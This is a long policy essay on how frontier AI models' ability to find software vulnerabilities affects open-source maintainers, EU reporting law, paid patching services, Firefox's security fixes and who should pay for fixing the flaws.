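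Manufacturers have to report severe security incidents, and vulnerabilities that attackers have demonstrably used, so most of the flaws that labs find don't trigger a report. But suppose the maker of a photo-editing program learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers have broken in through the libpicture overflow. The company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must also tell the affected users.

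The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each report has to be entered manually because the website doesn't yet accept automatic submissions. In exceptional cases, the national team can delay sharing a report with other countries, which matters if no fix exists yet.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of guidance that the European Commission issued in July 2026, the reporting duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. The manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw in libpicture that attackers have used only against other companies' products. Under the guidance, a security update can also make something legally a new product, with new checks, if it brings risks that the manufacturer hadn't foreseen. A size check wouldn't normally do this, but an upgrade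 that opens a new connection to the internet might.

ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) says that the law's fines appear to start only in December 2027, though no authority has confirmed this. The fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law.

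Open-source projects have lighter duties, which begin on 11 December 2027 and apply to "stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward will have to report exploited flaws in software it helps develop, but the law exempts it from fines. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) adds that stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. Libpicture's maintainer, an unpaid individual, is not a steward and normally wouldn't count as a manufacturer either.

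From the same date, the law will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to report it to the maintainer and share the code of any fix it has written. The requirement will cover labs' phone apps and desktop coding tools, which are products under the law, but generally not chatbots that people use only through a browser. A lab that finds the overflow in its own phone app won't be allowed to patch it without telling the maintainer. The duty begins only when the lab identifies a flaw, so the lab won't have to search libpicture with its best model.

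The law will also require manufacturers to fix flaws for at least five years, or longer if people can reasonably expect the product to last longer. This should eventually reduce the number of devices that nobody can update. The duty doesn't cover products sold before December 2027, such as a home security camera bought in 2020, unless someone substantially modifies them.

According to the guidance, a manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw if the maintainer already knows about it, if the project has no maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for fixes. The first exception should spare maintainers some duplicate reports. The last could become important, because several companies now sell fixes that don't come from the original maintainer.

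### Repaired versions for paying customers

In May 2026, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell, which lets subscribers download repaired versions of open-source packages. More than 6,500 were available when the Red Hat service went on sale. Red Hat described Lightwell as a $5 billion commitment with more than 20,000 engineers, and named Bank of America, Visa and nine other financial companies as early users.

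Lightwell's main attraction is backporting, which means adapting a fix to an older version. A bank that runs a five-year-old libpicture can get that same version with the size check added, without having to test five years of other changes. A more exclusive tier lets customers submit flaws and receive fixes under embargo. At launch, Red Hat limited it to the financial industry.

Chainguard's *Athena* describes a programme of the same name that collects flaws its members have found with frontier models. Members get private, repaired versions of the affected packages for 30 days before disclosure, and all customers of Chainguard's library service get them on the day of disclosure. Partners such as Cloudflare and Akamai receive details early so that they can block attacks on people who haven't updated. If a flaw exists only in old versions, Chainguard publishes the patch for everyone on disclosure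 day. If the newest version also has the flaw, Chainguard passes the fix to Akrites, the Linux Foundation's shared response team, which takes it to the project.

In this sequence, the maintainer hears about the flaw near the end, rather than first as in ordinary coordinated disclosure. The maintainer, who knows the code well, might therefore see the patch only after banks have been running it for weeks, and immediately notice that it rejects transparent pictures.

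### The case for fixing upstream

Sonatype's chief technology officer, Brian Fox, argues that the definitive fix for an actively maintained project belongs upstream, in the original project. He writes that open-source software became so useful because improvements accumulated in public and companies competed by building on them. If fixes accumulate in private collections instead, each customer may be safer while the shared code gets worse. Fox accepts that companies sometimes need backports and emergency patches because they can't always keep up with the original project.

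Red Hat and Chainguard don't openly disagree with any of this. Red Hat promises to submit its security fixes to the original projects. Lorenc writes that a fix in Chainguard's own collection is "the easy half", and that the most important fixes are the ones the projects accept. The disagreement is about who gets a fix first, and whether a company that sells fixes will work hard to give them away.

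All three companies have money at stake. Red Hat and Chainguard earn more when upgrading is difficult and the free version is unsafe. Sonatype sells competing tools and runs Maven Central, the main public registry for Java packages, so it has reason to prefer that fixes go through public registries.

| Approach | Who gets the fix first | Who can stay exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream only | Everyone who can install the newest version | People who need an old version, and slow updaters once the fix is public |
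| Lightwell | Subscribers, for the old versions it covers | People on old versions who don't subscribe |
| Athena | Members, for 30 days before disclosure | Non-members during those 30 days, then anyone who can't upgrade or apply a patch |

The paid services do valuable work that volunteers can't reasonably be expected to do. Libpicture's maintainer has three hours a week and shouldn't spend them repairing a version from 2021 for a bank, which should pay someone else to do it. The paid services are harder to defend when the flaw is also in the newest version, because everyone else runs vulnerable code while only members have the fix. This harms nobody if the flaw stays secret, but each additional member makes a leak more likely.

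Lorenc proposes a good test for such services. Customers should ask how long a typical fix takes and how many fixes the original projects have accepted, and ignore how many flaws the service has collected. He promised that Chainguard would publish its own results. But the most prominent number on Athena's page is a count of flaws collected, 21,175 "validated zero days". Red Hat's launch announcement gives a count of repaired packages.

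Getting fixes accepted is slow for everyone. In July, Chainguard wrote that only about 6% of one major programme's findings had reached the original projects, and estimated that even good coordination might work for at most half of projects. The 6% matches the share of Anthropic's reported findings that maintainers had patched by May. That share had doubled by November.

Unlike these companies, a lab doesn't rely on selling patched libraries for income, so it has little reason to withhold backports. After the maintainer accepts the size check, the lab's model could adapt it to the older versions of libpicture that people still use, and an engineer could test the results. The lab could publish these backports on the day of the release and request a CVE number so that scanners flag the old copies. The bank could then install the fix without a subscription, but the hospital would still need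 the maker of its viewing program to do the same.

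## Whether finding and fixing favours defenders

Premise 7 is that finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI helps defenders more than attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has made the boldest case for this. Its *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet) argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all.

If libpicture has 12 flaws and the maintainer fixes one, every attacker has only 11 left to exploit. The maintainer also needs only one good scan, while attackers who don't cooperate must each run their own. Mozilla adds that attackers used to benefit from a gap between what people and automatic tools could find. An expert could spend months looking for a single bug that the tools would miss, but no defender could search a whole program that thoroughly. Mozilla says that Claude Mythos Preview now closes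 this gap by finding every kind of flaw that human experts find.

The saving on scans probably matters less than the rest of the argument, because searching is becoming cheap for attackers too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, puts the cost of a long simulated attack on a company network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which completed less of the attack. Searching a large program's source code can cost much more, but a criminal group that expects to make millions won't mind paying to repeat a search that others have already done.

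### How many usable flaws a fix removes

A fix deprives attackers of a flaw only if they would otherwise have found it. If a defender fixes n flaws and attackers would have found a fraction p of them, the fixes remove about pn flaws that attackers could have used.

An imaginary browser has 80 flaws that attackers would find over the next two years. Its developers fix 100 flaws, including some of the 80. Each attacker has a 3% chance of finding any given remaining flaw.

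| | No fixes | 100 fixes, p = 5% | 100 fixes, p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable flaws removed | 0 | 5 | 70 |
| Usable flaws left | 80 | 75 | 10 |
| Chance that a given attacker finds at least one | 91% | 90% | 26% |

With a low p, the developers do a great deal of work and attackers hardly notice. With a high p, most attackers fail. But if 20 attackers search independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is still 99.8%, even with only ten flaws left. This is why defenders have long complained that an attacker needs only one opening. (Attackers who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so 20 of them may amount to far fewer independent searches.)

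A low p also makes fixing more dangerous, because attackers can learn from the fixes. If p is 5%, fixing 100 flaws reveals 95 that attackers would otherwise have missed, compared with 30 if p is 70%.

Even so, fixing can be worthwhile when p is very small, because break-ins are expensive. In *The Great Refactor* (2025), IFP, the think tank that published Brundage's proposal, assumes that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million and that each fix costs $3,000. On those figures, fixing 1,000 vulnerabilities costs $3 million and prevents five incidents that would have cost $24 million in total. The calculation leaves out attacks that the fixes make possible, and the 0.5% rate applies to a time when finding and exploiting a vulnerability took much more skill.

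### How often people find the same flaw

In 2017, before AI could do this work, two studies tried to measure rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in Firefox, Chrome, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 15% to 20% of them were discovered independently at least twice within a year.

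Neither figure measures p. RAND started with flaws that attackers might use and checked whether others found them, which is the reverse of what a defender wants to know. Herr and colleagues mostly counted people who reported flaws, and attackers don't report theirs.

Many flaws also last much longer than a year. If the chance of rediscovery stayed at 5.7% a year, the total chance over ten years would be 44%, and at 15% a year it would be 80%. The annual chance probably falls over time, because people find the easy flaws first. The Firefox bugs that AI found in 2026 included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Nobody had reported either one, despite constant attention from experts.

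AI has probably raised p, since attackers and defenders can now run the same or similar models on the same code. Several groups found the same PHP flaw in 2026, but coincidences like this are more likely to make the news than flaws that only one group found. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* adds that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to find once someone else has published it.

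A lab could measure p much more directly by giving a freely available model an old version of a program, from before a large clean-up, and having it search for flaws without hints. The share of the repaired flaws that the model finds would be a reasonable estimate of p for attackers who use it. The test would work best with flaws that became public after the model's training, and with a serious attacker's budget.

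### New code and new flaws

Aas (2026), a co-founder of Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites, accepts the argument that a program's flaws are finite, but not that defenders can finish fixing them. Each fix removes a flaw, but any change to the program, including a fix, can add another.

Suppose a program gains ten new flaws a month, and its developers find and fix 1% of the existing ones each month. The total settles at 1,000, where the developers fix ten flaws a month, as many as are added. In general, the total settles at the number of flaws added each month divided by the share fixed each month. If AI lets the developers fix 10% a month, the total falls towards 100 and stays there as long as they keep up that rate.

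Flaws introduced by the fixes make little difference to the total. In 1Password's FLAWED study, 2.2% of AI patches introduced a new vulnerability, and at that rate the total would settle at about 102 instead of 100. A surge of new code would matter more. If AI also let the developers write three times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, the total would settle at 300. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote the related risk that AI-written programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs could become harder to find as fast as the tools improve.

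Developers can slow the arrival of new bugs by having a model check each change before they accept it. Aas recommends this for all new code, and Mozilla said in May that it intended to start soon.

Aas guesses that projects with the means and the motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows how many there were. Developers can make a rough estimate by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one model finds nine flaws in libpicture and another finds eight, including six of the same ones. The second model has found two thirds of the first model's flaws. If its eight flaws are also two thirds of the total, there are 12. The two models found 11 between them, so about one is left. The estimate will be too low if both models overlook the same kinds of flaw.

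### What happened to Firefox

Firefox is the best public test of the optimistic argument, because Mozilla has both the staff to fix what AI finds and a way to update users quickly. Mozilla worked with Anthropic, and Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Version 150, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 that Mythos Preview had found.

The increase came partly from Mozilla's own system for running the models, not just from the newer model. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla built this system after the first batch. It sends copies of a model to search different files, has them write tests to prove that suspected flaws are real, and removes duplicates. Mozilla had already used it to find many flaws with Opus 4.6 before getting access to Mythos Preview.

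Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high in severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A "high" rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug. Mozilla doesn't normally build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use it, so some of the 180 may have been useless to attackers.

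An attacker also often needs more than one flaw. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that can't reach the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs one bug to take over the process and another to escape from it. Suppose attackers know ten bugs of the first kind and five of the second, and any bug of the first kind works with any of the second. They have 50 combinations. If Mozilla fixes 80% of each kind, two combinations are left, a fall of 96%. Fixing only some of the bugs therefore helps much more in software with layers like these than in a program such as libpicture, where the overflow may be enough by itself.

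Later releases should show whether the supply of flaws is running down, but the published counts measure different things.

| Firefox release | Published count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (April) | 271 | Flaws found with Mythos Preview |
| 154 (18 August) | 58 | 54 separate flaws and four groups of unstated size |
| Late September update | 76 | Flaws in the release, according to a news report |
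| 159 (late October) | 167 | All security fixes, according to a news report |

The August figure comes from Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 154. It includes four groups of bugs that Mozilla found itself. These groups could be very large, since three such groups in version 150 held 316 bugs. The September figure comes from Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, and the October figure from TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each of these bugs instead of grouping them. Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September. The apparent rise from 58 to 167 could therefore come entirely from the new way of counting.

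Reports from outsiders offer a fairer comparison, because Mozilla listed them separately throughout. Outsiders had reported 41 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. Firefox 154 alone included fixes for more than 40 bugs reported by outsiders, five of them by a researcher at OpenAI. Four months after the clean-up, people outside Mozilla were finding at least as many flaws as before, though probably more people were searching, and with better tools.

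In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities and suggested fixes for them, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. In its headline, TecStudio credits OpenAI's tools with all 167 of October's fixes, but OpenAI's own count suggests a large share came from elsewhere.

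There are clearly still flaws to find in Firefox. The 81 flaws could be old ones that Mythos Preview missed or new ones that developers have added since April. Old flaws would mean that each better model finds some that earlier models missed, while new ones would mean that Mozilla needs to check new code more carefully. Mozilla knows when each faulty line entered Firefox, so it could settle the question by publishing the dates.

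Fixes to Firefox can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 read security fixes that were in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla keeps its bug reports private until most users have updated, but an attacker who can read the fix may not need the report. More frequent releases help by shortening the time between the public fix and the update.

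### Danger now and safety later

Schneier expects AI to benefit attackers first and defenders in the end. In the short term, he expects attackers to use it to break into systems that nobody can patch and many more that people could patch but don't. He also thinks finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing it. In the long term, he expects developers to use AI to find and fix flaws as a normal part of writing software, and the models to write safer code in the first place.

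His view of exploits is plausible because an exploit has to work only once, on a target the attacker chooses, while a patch has to work for millions of users with different machines. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits that turn limited access to a computer into greater control. On the demanding PatchBench tests, even the best agents wrote fully correct patches only slightly more than half the time. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but neither result suggests that defenders have the easier job.

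Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a month, which seems to contradict Schneier. But it used more than 100 people, while GNOME took seven months to finish a much smaller set of reports. Aas expects this difference to decide who benefits. AI should help many projects catch up with the best-funded ones, as Firefox is doing with Chrome, which has always had more money for finding flaws. Aas thinks most projects without the means or motivation to use AI will become extremely vulnerable, because attackers can now quickly find software that has fallen behind.

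Some well-defended programs depend on these neglected projects. A lab might scan its own code every day and still run an image library that nobody has checked for years. Labs therefore have a reason to start with dependencies such as libpicture, where a fix is most likely to remove a flaw that someone else would soon find.

### How long the head start lasts

The case for acting quickly is that labs have the best models before most attackers do. If a lab's model can find flaws today that an attacker's model will find in six months, the lab has six months to get them fixed. The flaws it finds should also have a high p, because attackers will soon have a model of about the same ability.

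Researchers usually measure this head start by comparing closed models, which companies run on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks. It did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, released that February, and about as well on the simulated attacks as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

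In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, using GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of security skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark in tests by its developer, Z.ai, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But CyberGym no longer separates the best models well, and GLM-5.3 scored lower than both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for real flaws.

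Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so if the lag stays at six to seven months, open-weight models should match it in October or November 2026. The UK institute warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances that open models may take longer to match. But the head start may have been much shorter. Epoch AI notes that sceptics consider GPT-5.5 as good as Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, and OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 generally available by May. Its safeguards would have stopped some attackers, but probably not all.

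Defenders also have to finish all their work within this period. In the invented timetable for libpicture, the hospital installs the fix 65 days after the maintainer accepts it. A head start of 120 days therefore leaves the lab 55 days to find the flaw, check it and get a patch accepted, and a head start of 210 days leaves 145. Neither head start is long enough for hospital equipment that takes more than a year to update.

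Much of the time in Anthropic's effort has gone on the steps after finding a flaw. By 2 November, nearly seven months after it announced Mythos Preview, the company knew of patches for only about an eighth of the vulnerabilities it had reported. The head start helped somewhat, since maintainers probably fixed many of the most serious flaws first, but most of the reported flaws would still have been there for an open-weight model to find.

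Each new generation of models gives a lab another head start, which it can use to find and fix flaws that the previous generation missed. The head start is more useful if engineers and maintainers have already dealt with the old reports. Otherwise, the new model will mostly add to the backlog of unfixed bugs.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

Developers can also change a program so that a whole type of flaw becomes impossible or harmless. Mozilla did this after researchers reported several ways out of Firefox's sandbox that all relied on altering certain shared objects. It locked the objects by default instead of fixing each flaw separately. Mozilla later read the records of its AI searches and found many attempts at the same kind of escape, all of which had failed.

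The Great Refactor applies this idea to memory errors, which account for about 70% of vulnerabilities in programs written in C and C++. IFP proposes a non-profit organisation that would use AI to rewrite important open-source libraries in Rust, a language with strict rules about memory. The goal is to rewrite 100 million lines before 2030 for about $100 million. In ordinary Rust code, the file that triggers libpicture's overflow might still crash the program, but it couldn't overwrite adjacent memory.

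In the earlier example, a program that gained ten flaws a month settled at 100. If a move to Rust prevented seven of those ten, the total would settle at 30, even if scanning didn't improve. Rewriting also removes flaws that nobody has found, without revealing them one at a time to anyone who reads the changes. Google's Android team has had some success with this approach. IFP notes that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years.

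Rust doesn't stop a login page from letting in the wrong person, and IFP expects attackers to turn to other weaknesses as memory errors disappear. Defences against whole classes of flaws can also have flaws themselves. One of the bugs that AI found in Firefox allowed an escape from the sandbox that Mozilla uses to isolate other people's libraries. Mozilla, one of the first companies to adopt Rust, says it can't stop everything and rewrite decades of C++.

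Aas, who favours safer languages, thinks AI will make these conversions much easier, especially for projects with thorough tests. But rewriting takes longer than patching, so a lab that finds the overflow in libpicture should send the size check first. The library looks like a good candidate for a later rewrite, because it reads files from strangers and has one unpaid maintainer. However, its tests include no transparent pictures, so a Rust version could pass all of them and still fail to open those files. Someone would have to write better tests before the conversion, and the maintainer would have to learn Rust or find someone else to look after the new code.

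## Whether the labs should do the work and pay for it

Someone has to scan libpicture, review patches, write better tests and perhaps convert it to Rust, and all of this costs money. Under Premise 8, the labs should both do the work and pay for it. People who agree with this premise may mean different things: that labs are permitted to do the work, that it is in their interest, that they ought to do it, or that governments should make them.

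Labs are free to do this work, since open-source licences let anyone read and change the code. A lab needs nobody's permission to scan libpicture, but it needs the maintainer's consent to change the official version, and no licence entitles it to the maintainer's free time. The work is also in a lab's interest, though mainly for software the lab runs itself. Critics who say labs ought to do more than serves their own interests need a reason that would still apply if the labs gained nothing.

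### Why labs might have a duty

One common argument for making labs do the work and pay for it is that they have profited from other people's free work. Sharma (2023) writes that more than 97% of software uses open source, and that many of the people who build it are volunteers. Herpig (2024), in *A chilling near-miss shows how today’s digital infrastructure is vulnerable*, argues that governments and tech giants benefit enormously from free software and should both spend more on it. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, wants corporations to contribute people as well as money. But banks and phone makers use open-source code too. If a lab is one of 1,000 companies that benefit equally from libpicture, this argument makes it responsible for a thousandth of the library's upkeep.

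AI companies have a more specific responsibility, because their models have made attacks cheaper. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. Labs also sell coding tools, and Zorz's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) reports a warning that such tools give maintainers more code to review. This responsibility extends to software that the lab never uses, since attackers can use a model against any software.

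A lab can reply that its rivals would have built similar models anyway. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. The reply is somewhat persuasive for a single lab, but every lab can make it, which would leave none of them responsible for a risk they created together. The duty is probably stronger for models that attackers can use than for one that a lab restricts, as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

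Early access gives labs another duty. While only the lab has its strongest model, nobody else can look for the flaws that only this model finds. The lab should therefore search for them itself or let defenders use the model. This duty ends when similar models go on sale, and it doesn't determine who should pay for the patches, because people can write those without the model.

Labs can also afford the work. A frontier lab can pay an engineer to maintain libpicture far more easily than a museum that uses the library can. But so can Apple or a large bank. Wealth is therefore mostly useful for deciding how much each company should pay, among those that already have some other reason to contribute.

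### Secure code as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily be shut out. Street lighting is the usual example. A repaired libpicture is also a public good, because anyone may download it and copies never run out.

Suppose a thorough review of libpicture costs $30,000, and 1,000 companies would each avoid $100 in expected losses. The review is worth $100,000 to them together, but no company will spend $30,000 to save $100. Each can also hope that another company will pay. Now suppose one of the 1,000 is a lab that expects to save $40,000, because a break-in could expose its models' weights. The lab would pay for the whole review, and the other 999 companies would benefit for free.

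Self-interest can be enough reason for a lab to secure the libraries on its most sensitive servers. It isn't enough to get a library secured when its users are thousands of water plants that each have only a little to lose. If one lab is already paying for the work, the others also have no reason to share the cost.

Even the most widely used projects often have few people working on them. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year in 94% of the widely used projects studied. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* reports that PHP has only one full-time employee.

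The PHP Foundation's donation page lists about 800 backers at its lowest level, $5 a month, and about 70 supporters at $100 a month. If they all still give the minimum for their level, they bring in about $11,000 a month, which might pay for one senior engineer. Larger donors may add a good deal more. Constantin reports that after the PHP2Shell flaws became public, the foundation asked companies that run on PHP to fund PHP's security. In an article quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026), Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board, worries "that people will just not care enough to actually do anything about it".

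If voluntary payments fall short, governments could compel them. But if a law only required labs to scan open-source projects, labs could easily comply by sending maintainers more reports, and many maintainers can't handle the ones they have. Charging labs a fee to fund maintainers' time would avoid this problem and stop one lab from relying on another's spending. The fee would still exempt banks, phone makers and other large users. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers but doesn't require them to fund the projects.

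### What the work might cost

The plan to patch nearly all security-relevant open-source software had no budget, but the 2025 forum post that assessed it included a rough estimate of the cost:

| Percentile | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 5th | about $31 million |
| 50th (the median) | about $1.9 billion |
| 95th | about $168 billion |

The highest of these figures is more than 5,000 times the lowest. The mean is about $140 billion, over 70 times the median, because a few scenarios are extremely expensive. An AI generated the calculation and the post's author adjusted it. The author quoted the price of a cheap Google model, $0.15 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and $0.60 per million output tokens, but expected a model good enough for the job to cost more. The author thought the estimate was probably too low because it left out the costs of project setup, human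 reviewers and testing infrastructure, as well as complicated flaws that arise when several programs interact.

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, roughly 170 to 210 times the price of the Google model, but its search of OpenBSD still cost less than $20,000. At $20,000 each, searching 1,000 projects would cost $20 million and searching 100,000 would cost $2 billion. The total cost therefore depends heavily on the number of projects, which a lab can keep low by starting with its own dependencies.

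The main constraint is now the supply of reviewers, which the estimate left out. The Great Refactor proposal assumes that each fix costs $3,000. At that price, fixing all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidate findings would cost about $114 million, or less if many turned out to be duplicates or false alarms. That isn't much for a frontier lab, but finding people who know the code is harder. Greig quotes the PHP Foundation as saying that the few developers with deep knowledge of PHP's core were busy with other responsibilities, which helped to stall the fix for months. A donation could not have quickly produced more developers with that knowledge.

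The estimate also covers only a one-time effort. Labs should expect a yearly cost, because developers keep introducing flaws and better models find old ones that earlier models missed.

### What labs have committed

Most of the money that labs have announced is in the form of credits, which pay for use of their own models.

| Commitment in 2026 | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Seven companies and divisions, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (March) | $12.5 million | Grants |
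| Anthropic, Project Glasswing (April) | Up to $100 million | Credits |
| Anthropic, donations to open-source organisations (April) | $4 million | Cash |
| OpenAI, Patch the Planet (June) | No total in the announcement | Pay for outside researchers, ChatGPT Pro subscriptions and credits |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund (August) | $35 million | Credits |

Two of the Linux Foundation's security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the March grants (Linux Foundation, 2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business and one of the donors, says the grants are meant to help projects deal with a surge of AI-generated vulnerability reports. The labs are therefore helping to fund the response to a problem that their own models helped cause.

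Anthropic gave $2.5 million of its $4 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The $2.5 million may overlap with Anthropic's part of the March grants, since both went to the same two initiatives.

Anthropic has promised $135 million in credits, about 34 times its $4 million in donations. Brundage points out that credits cost AI companies much less than their face value, because the companies sell tokens at a profit. If a lab spends 40 cents to provide each dollar's worth of tokens, $135 million in credits costs it $54 million. The Glasswing credits also cover partners such as Apple and JPMorganChase, which can afford their own tokens.

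Other companies mix the two forms. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announces another $5.5 million in "Azure credits and funding". Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, sells the Azure cloud service.

### Credits and maintainers' time

Writing about the Defender Advantage Fund, The Next Web said that "credits are not maintainers" and that such a fund helps projects that already have people to run the model. Libpicture's maintainer could use credits to find 50 more bugs but would still have only three hours a week to fix them.

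Credits can free up time indirectly, but only if an organisation already pays for tokens and can spend the savings on staff. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that the fund will go to organisations that help maintainers, starting with a few large grants. Some of these organisations probably have engineers. The fund will support patching, automation and designs that resist whole classes of attack, not only finding more bugs.

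Cash can pay for people directly. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes a programme that began in May 2026 and now funds 26 security engineers in 11 open-source communities, including PHP, Rust and the Linux kernel. The engineers check findings before maintainers see them, help with fixes and deal with emergencies. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, the programme costs about $5 million a year, and $35 million in cash would pay for 175 engineers for a year.

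Alpha-Omega projects that its engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or roughly 11 per engineer per week. This number is only a rough guide, because it is extrapolated from two-week surveys and counts checking a finding the same as fixing it, which takes much more work. The evidence from Drupal, a system for building websites, is firmer. With help from a funded team, Drupal's volunteers published 256 security advisories between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months.

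Even cash can't always buy a maintainer's time. The engineers' contracts ran for six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme for another six. A volunteer with a permanent job and a mortgage would be unwise to resign for such a short contract. Longer grants and part-time pay would help, but the maintainer of libpicture may not want a second job.

### What labs gain from the work

Labs gain publicity and customers from this work. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund and a new paid scanning option for businesses in the same post, and OpenAI launched Patch the Planet alongside a programme for security companies that build its models into their products.

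This motive doesn't make the patches worse, because if a lab removes libpicture's overflow to impress a bank, the overflow is still gone. But it can affect which work gets done. A count of 10,000 flaws makes a better headline than a new set of tests or a fix adapted to a five-year-old version, though the tests and the adapted fix may protect more people. Labs could reduce this bias by publicizing the number of accepted or installed fixes as prominently as the number of findings.

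Recipients also have reasons not to criticise the labs that fund them. The Linux Foundation is a Glasswing partner and received some of Anthropic's donations. Its *Introducing Project Glasswing* presents the project as a response to "a potentially catastrophic situation". That may be right, but the foundation is not the best judge of a programme run by one of its donors.

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, warns labs against turning open-source projects into "de facto testbeds" for their models and using the results as leverage to win business contracts. It asks labs for restraint and more openness. When it wrote in June, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries in its public ledger. The Atlantic Council argues that labs could publish combined figures on the types of flaws they find, the cost of finding them, and how labs deal with maintainers, without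 exposing any unfixed flaw.

That request is reasonable, and coordinated disclosure doesn't justify refusing it. The charge about testbeds is weaker when a project has asked for OpenAI's engineers or Anthropic's scans, because it has agreed to take part. It applies better to a volunteer who receives 20 unrequested reports of minor flaws, since handling them is unpaid work that also helps the lab measure its model. The lab should limit what it sends to maintainers rather than what it looks for, because scanning less would help attackers, who won't hold back.

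### The stock of unfixed flaws

If a lab keeps scanning but slows its reports, it accumulates a secret list of weaknesses in other people's software. By November, Anthropic had nearly 33,000 more candidate bugs than it had reported. Many of these must be duplicates, false alarms or trivial bugs, but the rest would be valuable to a spy agency. A thief could steal the list, an employee could sell it, or a government could demand it.

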